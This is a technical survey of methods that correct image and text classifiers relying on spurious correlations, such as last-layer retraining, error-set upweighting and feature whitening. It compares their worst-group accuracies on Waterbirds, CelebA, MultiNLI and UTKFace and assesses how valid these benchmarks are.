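The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Suppose the ERM network gives "blond" a probability of 0.95 for each woman and 0.2 for each man. With γ = 4, each man has exp(4 × 0.75), or about 20, times the weight of each woman. The men's share of the weight in the blond class rises from 6% to 56% without any gender labels.

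Hill and colleagues therefore see AFR as an indirect way to balance groups. They argue this from the formula and do not measure how much weight each group receives. The argument is convincing for datasets where the spurious attribute causes many of the errors. It is weaker for MultiNLI, where few of BERT's errors involve a misleading negation word, so most of the extra weight should go to other difficult or mislabelled pairs.

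### A direct test on MultiNLI

Ravuru and Srivastava compared retraining only the last layer (the "head") with a version of DFR that updates the whole network on the same balanced data. They scored both on the six standard negation groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 (4.1) | 71.3 (5.0) |
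| DFR, head only | 37.9 (8.1) | 70.9 (3.5) |
| DFR, whole network | 68.6 (2.9) | 74.0 (3.3) |

These figures come from MultiNLI's official development set, where the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, contains 87 examples. Sagawa and colleagues' test set has 1,148 such pairs, so scores on the two splits are not comparable. Each mistake on the development set lowers the group's accuracy by 1.1 points. Head-only DFR with BERT got an average of 33 examples right, compared with 54 for ERM, a drop too large to be noise. Updating the whole network gained only about six examples with BERT and two or three with RoBERTa, which could be noise.

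Two differences from standard DFR could have contributed to this drop. First, Ravuru and Srivastava defined their groups by cues that their own system had found the networks to exploit, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including negation, word overlap and sentence length. They balanced the data for each cue separately and then combined the results. Second, they took the examples from the training data, which the network had already learned to fit, whereas standard DFR uses held-out data.

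The comparison between the two versions of DFR is more informative because both used the same groups. Updating the whole network avoided the collapse, so the frozen features must be part of the problem with BERT. The measurements of reliance on the cues also support this. On edited sentences like those described earlier, head-only DFR reduced the change in BERT's probabilities by 62.3% and whole-network DFR by 61.9%. The new last layer apparently relied less on the cues, yet it still misclassified more of the hardest pairs. This measure is imperfect because a classifier that is less confident about everything also shows smaller changes.

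BERT was unstable under the original DFR settings too. With the L1 penalty, its overall accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, compared with about 84.6% for ERM. RoBERTa scored between 87.3% and 87.6% in all three. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's features already separate the groups well enough for a linear classifier to find a consistent solution. They switched to the L2 penalty for their main comparison.

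### Whitening the features

Retraining can also change which features the last layer relies on, without changing the training examples. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* does this by centring the features, removing the correlations between them and giving them equal variance. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features, like a new last layer.

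A linear classifier with a small penalty on its weights tends to rely on features that vary widely, because it can use them with small weights. Suppose the background feature is 5 for water and −5 for land, while the bird feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. To give an aligned bird a score of at least 1 with the correct sign, the classifier needs a weight of 0.2 on the background feature or 1 on the bird feature. The penalty is the square of the weight, so it is 0.04 for the background and 25 times larger for the bird. The classifier can then use other, irrelevant features to memorize the few misaligned birds.

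If v_k is the weight on direction k after whitening and λ_k is that direction's variance before whitening, the penalty on the original features equals Σ v_k²/λ_k. Fitting the classifier to whitened features replaces this with Σ v_k², which does not favour directions with high variance.

The whitening paper tests this on artificial data in which the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time and varies five times as widely as the intended feature. Its formula for large samples implies that, after whitening, the intended feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the cue about 0.02. Real features are more complicated, but the benchmark results partly agree with the theory.

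The 13.5-point gain from whitening on Waterbirds, mentioned earlier, was over a class-balanced probe fitted to the unchanged features. Whitening beat *standardization* by 23.6 points. Standardization scales each feature separately and leaves the correlations between features unchanged. On CelebA, whitening's gains over both methods were statistically significant. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier towards lower-variance directions without significantly changing its accuracy. The results were similar with newer networks, except that whitening and standardization performed about equally well on CelebA.

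Whitening assumes that the spurious feature is the one with high variance, which isn't guaranteed. Negation may be an exception, and the paper adds that a classifier may need negation to recognize entailment. The paper does not test these two possibilities separately.

Combining whitening with DFR or AFR helped significantly only on Waterbirds. DFR's gain there may be partly due to the paper's unusual split, which has only 13 waterbirds on land in the validation set. Each balanced sample therefore contained 52 images, about a tenth of what the standard validation set allows, and every sample reused the same 13 birds. The gain might be smaller with more data. On MultiNLI, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points when combined with NeuronTune, a method that removes features with unusually high values on misclassified examples.

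### Why MultiNLI is different

Last-layer retraining can work for text, not just images. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on CivilComments, head-only DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% with BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% with RoBERTa. It did better than updating the whole network, although only slightly with RoBERTa. Results on two text datasets were therefore opposite, even though the kinds of network and the automatic method of defining groups were the same.

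Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the contrast to the structure of the cues. On CivilComments, mentions of identity mostly push the network towards one label, "toxic", and the network already separates toxic comments from others. On MultiNLI, the cues are spread over three labels and depend on how two sentences relate, which they consider too complicated for a new last layer to correct.

This explanation is plausible because a linear layer computes a weighted sum of its features. Retraining it can reduce the weight of "contains a negation word" in the contradiction score, but the change is the same for every pair. Whether "never" makes a hypothesis false depends on the premise, and earlier layers have to compute that. If BERT's features don't contain the answer, changing the final weights can't add it. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the last layer can give background features zero weight.

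By this argument, however, retraining should bring a limited gain on MultiNLI rather than a collapse. If negation counts less towards contradiction, the model should still classify more neutral pairs correctly, though it will also misclassify some contradictions. BERT's fall to 37.9% is probably due more to how Ravuru and Srivastava built their retraining data, especially since Hill and colleagues found that group-balanced retraining helped.

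Feature quality also matters. RoBERTa lost almost nothing from head-only retraining, and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was much higher with DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, in the whitening paper. Better features might make last-layer retraining safer on MultiNLI, but they also raise the ERM baseline and leave less for retraining to fix.

Wrong labels could add to the difficulty. Neutral pairs with negation make up 1% of the original training set but a sixth of a group-balanced one. If one in nine of them is really a contradiction, as in the earlier example, balancing the groups gives those errors about 17 times as much influence.

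A useful experiment would be to retrain BERT's last layer on held-out pairs where negation is equally common under all three labels but no more frequent than in the original data. Repeating the experiment while training the whole network would show how much of the remaining problem comes from the features.

### UTKFace

Neither Hill and colleagues nor the whitening paper includes UTKFace. Mao and colleagues list it among their datasets, but the results in their main text are for CelebA. Their method adds a fairness penalty to DFR, for instance one that grows when error rates differ between men and women. They draw the balanced sample from the training and validation data combined. On CelebA, applying the penalty only to the last layer gave fairer results on new photographs than applying it to the whole network, which tended to be fair only on the photographs it had trained on. The penalty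 lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

DFR would be easy to try on Hong and Yang's versions of UTKFace, because they removed most of the misaligned faces themselves and could use some of those faces as held-out data. With gender as the label and age as the attribute, DFR should help most with adult women, whom an ERM network tends to misclassify as men. It may help less with boys and girls, whose gender is hard to tell from a small photograph.

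Hong and Yang's training set has only 134 adult women, so a held-out set with another 100 would give DFR 75% more examples of the hardest group. For a fair comparison, ERM and BiasBal should also be trained on those photographs.

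## Finding misaligned examples without group labels

DFR and group DRO need labels for the spurious attribute on at least some examples. Other methods estimate which training examples are misaligned and give them more influence. They rely on the assumption that a network learns the spurious attribute before it learns the features that define the label. A network that has trained only briefly, or that researchers have steered towards easy patterns, should then classify mostly by the attribute. It should get most aligned examples right and most misaligned ones wrong, so its mistakes can stand in for the missing group labels.

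There is some direct evidence for the assumption. *SelecMix* reports that, early in training, a network's features clustered images by the spurious attribute on three datasets: coloured digits, corrupted photographs, and faces in which age correlates with gender. But the paper also acknowledges that such datasets are built in a way that makes the assumption true, and that nobody knows how often it holds elsewhere.

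### Two networks or two rounds of training

Learning from Failure (LfF), a method by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side and deliberately biases the first. The first network's loss is the generalized cross-entropy (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns mainly from examples it already classifies well, which should strengthen its reliance on the spurious attribute.

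The second network is the one that users will keep. It trains on the same examples, each with the weight

W(x) = ℓ_B(x) / (ℓ_B(x) + ℓ_D(x)),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the ordinary classification losses of the biased network and the second network. Nam and colleagues call this the relative difficulty of the example. Suppose the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 for a waterbird on land, and the second network gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 for the correct label, the weight is only 0.09.

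Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, uses a fixed list instead of a changing weight:

1. Train a network by ERM for a small number of epochs.
2. List the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Put λ copies of each listed example in the training set, and train a new network on the result by ERM.

The length of the first round matters a lot. The list would be almost empty after full training, but stopping too early leaves many mistakes unrelated to the attribute.

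### An error set for Waterbirds

The Waterbirds training set has 240 misaligned images. Suppose that JTT's first network makes the invented mistakes below, and that λ is 20.

| Group | Images | Misclassified | Images after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 60 | 4,638 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 130 | 2,654 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 50 | 1,006 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 120 | 3,337 |
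| Total | 4,795 | 360 | 11,635 |

The error set contains 360 images, of which 180 are misaligned. Its *precision*, the share of its images that are misaligned, is 180/360, or 50%. Its *recall*, the share of all misaligned images that it contains, is 180/240, or 75%. The error set of a rule that used only the background would score 100% on both.

Copying the images on even this imperfect list weakens the correlation between background and bird, lowering the odds ratio from 359 to 5.8, because half the copies are misaligned, compared with 5% of the original images. It also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 37%, because the invented network makes more mistakes on the rarer class, as real networks often do. Some of JTT's benefit on Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore come from balancing the classes.

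Park, Jung and colleagues measured real error sets on Waterbirds. JTT's error set contained 239 images, of which 117 were misaligned (49.0% precision), and it missed about half of all the misaligned images (48.8% recall). An ordinary network misclassified 74 images, of which 28 were misaligned (37.8% precision, 11.7% recall). Their own biased network, which they forced to use highly redundant features, reached about 55% on both measures.

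JTT still worked well on the image benchmarks. Its original worst-group accuracies were 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 72.6% on MultiNLI. *Let Samples Speak* lists these beside 72.6%, 47.2% and 68.1% for ordinary training, gains of about 14, 34 and 4.5 points. The JTT scores depend on using validation group labels to tune λ and the length of the first round.

### Making the guess more reliable

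A single biased network gives unstable results. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues measured the share of a network's mistakes on CelebA that were on misaligned examples. The share varied strongly with the learning rate, and different starting parameters alone could change it by up to 4 points.

They replaced the single network with a committee. On CelebA it had 40 small classifiers, each trained on its own random subset of 300 images, which would contain only two or three blond men on average. If c(x) of the m members classify image x correctly, its weight in training the main classifier is

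w(x) = 1 / (c(x)/m + 0.02).

An image has a weight of 0.98 if every committee member classifies it correctly, 1.9 if half of them do, and 50 if none do. The members also learn to imitate the main classifier on images outside their own subsets. As the main classifier improves on some of the misaligned images, the committee does too, and more of the weight goes to images that are still difficult.

The committee method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on CelebA, compared with published results of 70.6% for LfF and 81.1% for JTT. However, those two results come from a ResNet-50, while Kim and colleagues built their classifiers on features from a ResNet-18 trained on the images without labels. A plain classifier on the same features reached only 38.5%, so most of the improvement comes from the committee and its weights.

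Another option is to use features from inside the network. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch and fitted a simple classifier to the features at each layer. On Waterbirds, the early-layer classifiers got nearly every misaligned image wrong, so using their mistakes to find these images gave a recall close to 100%. But they also got many aligned images wrong, and the reported precision was only 10–20%. If both figures applied to the whole Waterbirds training set, this method would flag between 1,200 and 2,400 of its 4,795 images.

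The early layers made more confident mistakes on misaligned images, with a larger margin between the two most likely labels, so confidence made these images easier to identify. Tiwari and colleagues therefore gave more weight to confident mistakes when training a small network to imitate a larger one. The small network reached 89.8% on Waterbirds, 89.6% on CelebA and 78.9% on MultiNLI. These scores don't show what is possible without group labels, because the larger network was trained with group DRO, which uses them.

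A network's mistakes can also reveal which cue it uses. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) splits a trained network's internal activity into a small set of visual concepts, then calculates how the activity would have to change to correct each misclassified image. A concept is suspect if these corrections tend to add it to images the network failed to put in a class and remove it from images the network wrongly put in that class. Suppressing the suspect concepts, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

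On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the other concepts. The difference was much smaller on CelebA, where the average correlation with gender was 0.16 for the suspect concepts and 0.12 for the others. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their method struggles to represent an attribute as broad as gender, and that the shortage of blond people may add to the problem. Gender may also influence the network through several features, such as hair length and makeup, none of which closely matches the gender annotation.

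### Below ordinary training on UTKFace

LfF did worse than ordinary training on all four UTKFace tasks in *SelecMix*. The table shows unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Label | Attribute | Ordinary training | LfF | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Age | 74.1 | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| Age | Gender | 92.0 | 84.9 | 92.1 |
| Race | Gender | 77.7 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Gender | Race | 88.7 | 77.8 | 88.9 |

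One likely reason is that UTKFace has too many misaligned images for LfF's biased network to stay biased. About one face in eleven is misaligned in these versions. The paper tested how well LfF's biased network identified the spurious attribute. On an artificial dataset, its accuracy was 77.4% when 0.5% of the training images were misaligned, but 55.6% when 5% were. On a set of faces with age as the label and gender as the attribute, it was 51.1%, hardly better than chance. If the biased network doesn't follow the attribute, the weights emphasize faces that are difficult for other reasons, and the second network learns little from the others.

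LfF may also help a poorly trained network more than a well-trained one. On the CelebA makeup task, its unbiased accuracy was 66.2%, compared with the 62.0% that Kim and colleagues list for ordinary training. Hong and Yang's ordinary network reached 76.0%, though under a different set-up.

JTT's results on UTKFace suggest that it can also lose more accuracy on aligned examples than it gains on misaligned ones. With gender as the label and age as the attribute, Park, Jung and colleagues found that JTT raised accuracy on the misaligned faces from 45.4% to 63.8% but lowered unbiased accuracy from 71.0% to 69.4%. Accuracy on the aligned faces must therefore have dropped from about 97% to 75%. With race as the label and gender as the attribute, accuracy on the misaligned faces rose by 5.5 points and unbiased accuracy fell by 1.9. Worst-group accuracy might still have improved.

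### How SelecMix differs

SelecMix creates new misaligned images by blending existing ones. It first trains an auxiliary network, without attribute labels, to place images with similar spurious attributes close together. The network's loss pulls together the features of images with the same label, with more weight on pairs that are already similar. Under the timing assumption, those pairs share the attribute as well as the label.

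For each image in a batch, SelecMix then chooses a partner that probably contradicts the correlation. The partner can be the least similar image with the same label or the most similar image with a different label. If the first image is an adult man, the first rule would ideally choose a boy and the second an adult woman. The blended image is

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xₖ,

where xₖ is the partner and λ is a random number no greater than 0.5. The blend takes the partner's label. Since most training images are aligned, the partner will often be misaligned, and the blend then counts as another misaligned example with some of the first image mixed in.

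SelecMix held up better on UTKFace partly because it changed ordinary training very little. The researchers kept the ordinary loss on every original face at full weight and added the loss on blended faces at a weight of 0.1. They also used only partners with the same label, which is safer when the auxiliary network is poor. On corrupted photographs, replacing the auxiliary network with LfF's biased one lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for same-label partners and 8.1 points for different-label partners.

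This caution also limited the gains. The 2.9-point gain for gender with age is clear, but the other three gains are below one point, two of them below 0.3. Hong and Yang's losses, which use the attribute labels, gained up to 6.8 points over their own baseline on gender with age. That comparison is indirect because the two papers' baselines differ by almost two points.

SelecMix needs no attribute labels for training. In its main experiments, however, the researchers reported each method's best accuracy on the test set, which was unbiased for most of the datasets. Choosing a model this way uses group information that a user without group labels would not have.

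### When the spurious attribute is slower to learn

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested the timing assumption directly in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They built a dataset in which a classifier must recognise four types of scene, and used an image generator to add an object that usually went with the type of scene. In the fast version, each type of scene had one kind of object, such as golf balls for recreational scenes. In the slow version, each had three kinds, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls for recreational scenes, so a network needs longer to learn them. In both versions, the network learns the objects before the scenes.

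They tested JTT and two other methods that infer the groups, SPARE and EIIL. SPARE clusters a network's outputs within each class early in training, then samples the clusters equally. EIIL searches for the division of the data on which a trained network behaves least consistently, then applies group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels for training | Fast cue | Slow cue |
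|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | no | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | no | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | no | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group balancing | yes | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | yes | 64.7 | 65.5 |

The slow cue did less harm to ordinary training but was harder to correct using guessed groups. JTT was within a point of true group balancing for the fast cue and 14 points behind for the slow one. When the researchers checked the guesses, they found that the methods put more of the misaligned images in the majority groups with the slow cue. They attribute this to the early network already relying partly on the scene, so that it classifies some misaligned images correctly. EIIL's score did not fall, however. It uses a trained network and depends less directly on catching the mistakes early.

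On datasets with more groups, JTT also fell further behind the best method that used group labels for training. Its worst-group accuracy was 7 points lower on Waterbirds and 9.5 points lower on CelebA, which have four groups each, and between 13 and 16 points lower on three datasets with eight or sixteen groups. The datasets differ in many other ways, and Joshi, Xue and colleagues say that nobody can vary the number of groups while keeping everything else constant.

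More classes caused a different problem. Methods that improved worst-group accuracy usually kept their average accuracy with two classes, but with four, the methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy. The researchers suggest that finding misaligned examples is then no longer enough, because copying unusual ones teaches the network little about the class. MultiNLI has three classes and six groups, so it may have both problems to some degree, but the study used only image datasets. The researchers also tuned every method on validation data with group labels, so the results are closer to the best these methods can do than to what a user without group labels would get.

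### Negation or plain difficulty?

As the group counts suggested, few of BERT's mistakes on MultiNLI should involve a misleading negation word. If JTT's first network misclassifies 18% of all training pairs and 35% of the misaligned ones, its list of mistakes will contain about 37,100 pairs, with only 3.3% of them misaligned.

Wrong labels could easily outnumber the misaligned pairs. At the 5.6% disagreement rate that Williams and colleagues found, the training set would contain about 11,500 doubtful labels. If the first network disagreed with all of them, they would make up almost a third of the list. Copying these examples would teach the second network many wrong answers, which may help explain why JTT's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 78.6%, compared with 82.1% for ordinary training.

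A list with low precision can still be useful, because the correlation with negation depends on the balance of labels among the pairs that contain a negation word. Suppose the network also misclassifies 5% of the contradictions with negation, and JTT includes each mistake six times. The share of contradictions among pairs with negation then falls from 76% to 59%, because the misaligned pairs are much more likely to be on the list. JTT would weaken the correlation even though nearly all the copied pairs are unrelated to it. This could explain JTT's 4.5-point gain on MultiNLI.

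These error rates are invented, and the real ones depend on when the first round of training stops. Recording BERT's mistakes in each of the six groups at regular intervals during the first epoch would show whether it relies on negation early. If it does, misaligned pairs should make up a larger share of the mistakes at first than later. If their share hardly changes, the list reflects how hard the examples are in general more than a bias the network learned early.

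LfF has another weakness on a dataset like MultiNLI, where 93% of the pairs are neutral. That makes MultiNLI more similar to Kuang and colleagues' digits with one informative colour than to Waterbirds, and LfF lowered accuracy on those digits.

### Recent methods for both images and text

*Let Samples Speak* (December 2025) introduces Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). The method relies on the assumption that the spurious feature is stronger than the feature that defines the label, rather than on timing. It averages an ERM network's features for each class. An example that is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average is probably misaligned.

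Suppose each bird has two features. The first is 2 on water and −2 on land, and the second is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If 95% of the images are aligned and the classes are equally common, the averages are (1.8, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.8, −1) for landbirds. A waterbird on land has the features (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird average but 4.0 from the landbird average, so NSF puts it in the suspected minority.

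The paper proves that this separates the two groups perfectly in a simplified model if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the share of aligned examples and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the other one. B must be greater than about 1.05 when 95% of examples are aligned, and greater than about 2.2 when 60% are. The model assumes that the attribute always points to one of two labels, which doesn't match MultiNLI.

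For each class, NSF then takes the midpoint between the averages of the suspected minority and the majority. In the example, the midpoint for waterbirds is (0, 1), which keeps the information about the bird and removes the background. NSF learns to rescale and shift each feature so that every example moves towards the midpoint of its class. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of examples from the suspected minority and the majority, leaving out suspected minority examples that the rescaling did not bring closer to the correct class.

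On Waterbirds, rescaling the features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, and balanced sampling alone raised it to 86.9%. Together they reached 91.4% in this test. When the researchers learned the rescaling from two random groups instead of the two suspected ones, accuracy was only 74.0%, so the guesses contain useful information. However, they learned the rescaling with validation data, where the backgrounds are evenly split, and this probably makes the minority easier to represent.

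The paper's heat maps for CelebA are puzzling. In them, the original network concentrates on the hair and the corrected one on the face, which the paper presents as a success. But hair colour is the label in this task, so a network should rely on the hair. The higher worst-group accuracy is evidence of improvement, but the heat maps don't explain it.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes MARLA, which also corrects a trained network's last layer. Like AFR, it gives held-out examples more weight when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. It finds the few directions along which the features of the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the network's scores using only those directions. This limit makes it harder to fit accidental patterns in the network's mistakes. On Waterbirds, MARLA reached 90.1%, while retraining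 the whole last layer with the same example weights reached 82.0% and varied by 4.5 points between runs.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first row is the baseline from *Let Samples Speak*. MARLA's own baselines were 69.1%, 57.6% and 66.4%.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 |
| JTT | validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
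| AFR | validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| NSF | none | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 |
| MARLA | none | 90.1 | 82.8 | 69.7 |
| MARLA | validation | 90.7 | 85.0 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

*Let Samples Speak* marks JTT and AFR as using no group labels, but the MARLA paper points out that both use them for tuning, and JTT loses most of its advantage without them. To tune without group labels, the MARLA paper chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels.

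NSF closed 98% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA, but only 52% on MultiNLI. JTT closed 75%, 81% and 47%. MARLA improved on its own baselines by 21 and 25 points on the image datasets, but by only 3.3 on MultiNLI. Using validation group labels did not improve its MultiNLI result. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, which the MARLA paper includes in its comparison without group labels, also did worst on MultiNLI, with 69.3% against 91.0% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA.

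## Do the benchmarks agree on the best method?

No method performs best on all of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and a method's score on one of them poorly predicts its score on another. Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between the datasets, and the rest from how researchers tune and score the methods, which networks they use, and how few test examples the worst group contains.

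Most of the comparable scores come from SubpopBench, a software library and set of experiments by Yang and colleagues. They ran 20 methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI but not UTKFace. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one three times.

Bell and colleagues used published worst-group accuracies to calculate how the methods' scores correlated across datasets. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++, a collection of photos of objects in settings such as grass, rock and water. DFR had the best score on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

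Yang and colleagues also report scores for a harder setting, in which researchers have no group labels for training or tuning. In this setting, methods that normally balance the groups balance the classes instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for some of the methods. Mixup blends pairs of training examples, and CRT retrains the last layer with the classes balanced.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
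|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| LfF | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 65.4 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 |

The list has 17 methods, but Mixup and LISA have identical scores, so they count as one. Across these 16 methods, the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.34, or 0.10 without DFR. The correlation with MultiNLI is −0.13 for Waterbirds and 0.22 for CelebA. With so few methods, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

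DFR's large lead on Waterbirds is probably partly due to the dataset's evenly split validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups within each class. This is not true of CelebA's validation set, and DFR leads CRT there by 4 points, compared with 13 on Waterbirds. DFR also has the highest score on NICO++ in this setting, so its poor rank in Bell and colleagues' comparison depends on the test conditions.

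The methods can hardly be ranked on MultiNLI, because none beats ERM by more than 0.4 points and ERM itself varies by 2.3 points between runs. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they balanced only the training of the final classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance, but it did not improve on datasets dominated by attribute imbalance, the only problem they list for MultiNLI. They conclude that the features from ordinary training are good enough for some of these problems but not all.

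### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues asked whether some benchmarks are better than others at measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They evaluated 22 methods with the SubpopBench software, this time with group labels available throughout, and proposed three tests:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
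- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods alike, and benchmarks that pose different problems should not.

The third test needs a measure of how similar two problems are. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task, which they call K:

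K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X is the set of test inputs from the worst group, and Y is their correct labels. M_ERM is a network trained the ordinary way. M_RW is the same kind of network trained with group upweighting, or reweighting, which discourages it from using the spurious attribute. K is high if M_RW gives the correct labels a much higher probability than M_ERM does.

If an ordinary network gives "blond" a probability of 0.07 for a typical blond man and a reweighted one gives it 0.76, the ratio is about 11. Its natural logarithm is 2.39, the value of K that Bell and colleagues report for CelebA. Read the same way, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting multiplies the probability of the correct label by 3.7. For MultiNLI, K is −0.15, so reweighting lowers the probability by about 14%.

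For each benchmark, they then compared its correlation with each other benchmark to the difference in K between the two. The convergent validity score is how much the correlation falls for each unit of difference in K, so a higher score is better. The table includes two datasets they built as checks, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
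|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR | 87.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA | 87.0% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Reweighting | 90.5% |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO | 72.5% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO | 91.8% |
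| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO | 75.6% |

### What K adds to group counts

Animals vs. Plants shows why a measure based only on counts is not enough. Its attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, and its groups are the same sizes as those in Waterbirds, so the odds ratio is also the same. But a linear classifier on pretrained features could not identify the continent better than chance. A cue that a network can't detect does little harm, so K is much lower than for Waterbirds.

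CelebA offers a more natural example. In *Let Samples Speak*, the baseline has a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% when the label is hair colour and the misleading cue is gender. When the paper swapped the two, so that the network predicted gender, ordinary training reached 90.6%. The images, groups and odds ratio are the same in both cases. The paper reports that its method gained only 1.9 points on the swapped task, so a dataset can be a good or a poor test of debiasing depending on which annotation researchers choose to predict.

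Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the background relatively more useful, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. The mutual information between label and attribute did not change in either case.

### Why MultiNLI fails the third test

MultiNLI passes the first two tests. It fails the third because its agreement with other benchmarks does not depend on how close their K values are. Bell and colleagues conclude that it is not a valid benchmark for spurious correlations, but add that they are criticizing how researchers have used the dataset, not the dataset itself.

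The evidence for this verdict is weak. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They acknowledge in a footnote that K cannot be compared across the two. The only other text benchmark was CivilComments, so MultiNLI has only one legitimate comparison, which is not enough to determine a slope. For the same reason, they left CivilComments out when they tested advice based on the closest benchmark, yet they still count CivilComments as valid.

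The value of −0.15 is also open to question, because K depends on reweighting being a good way to stop a network from using the cue. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that upweighting failed to improve on ERM, while group DRO gained more than 11 points. A negative K may therefore mean that reweighting is the wrong remedy for negation, rather than that negation does no harm. Bell and colleagues recalculated K with group DRO in place of reweighting, and the two sets of K values had a correlation of 0.97 across all their datasets and altered versions of them, although K can still change a lot for one dataset when the overall correlation is that high.

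There may also be a technical problem. Their appendix gives one learning rate, 0.001, for the networks behind K and does not mention a different one for BERT. The usual rate for fine-tuning BERT is around 0.00002, and BERT often fails to learn at much higher rates. They repeated the calculation with other learning rates and found correlations above 0.9 with the original values, but this check has the same weakness as the previous one.

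Waterbirds' good result also calls for some caution. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds made with the same script and group sizes, but with streets, downtowns, farms and fields as backgrounds. The two have the same K, and one would expect them to rank methods alike because they are nearly the same dataset. Each therefore gives the other a data point with high agreement and zero difference in K, which helps both reach the highest validity score in the table.

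Methods rank differently on MultiNLI than on the image benchmarks. If a rare word that affects meaning needs a different remedy from an image background, good benchmarks should produce different rankings. The difference would be a defect if all four benchmarks posed the same problem.

### Which methods were steady?

The best method differed between Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, as the table shows. It differed even between Waterbirds and Citybirds, though on Waterbirds LISA (87.0%) only narrowly beat reweighting (86.7%). DFR came first on Waterbirds in the earlier scores that Bell and colleagues analysed, so the best method can change between two sets of experiments with the same software.

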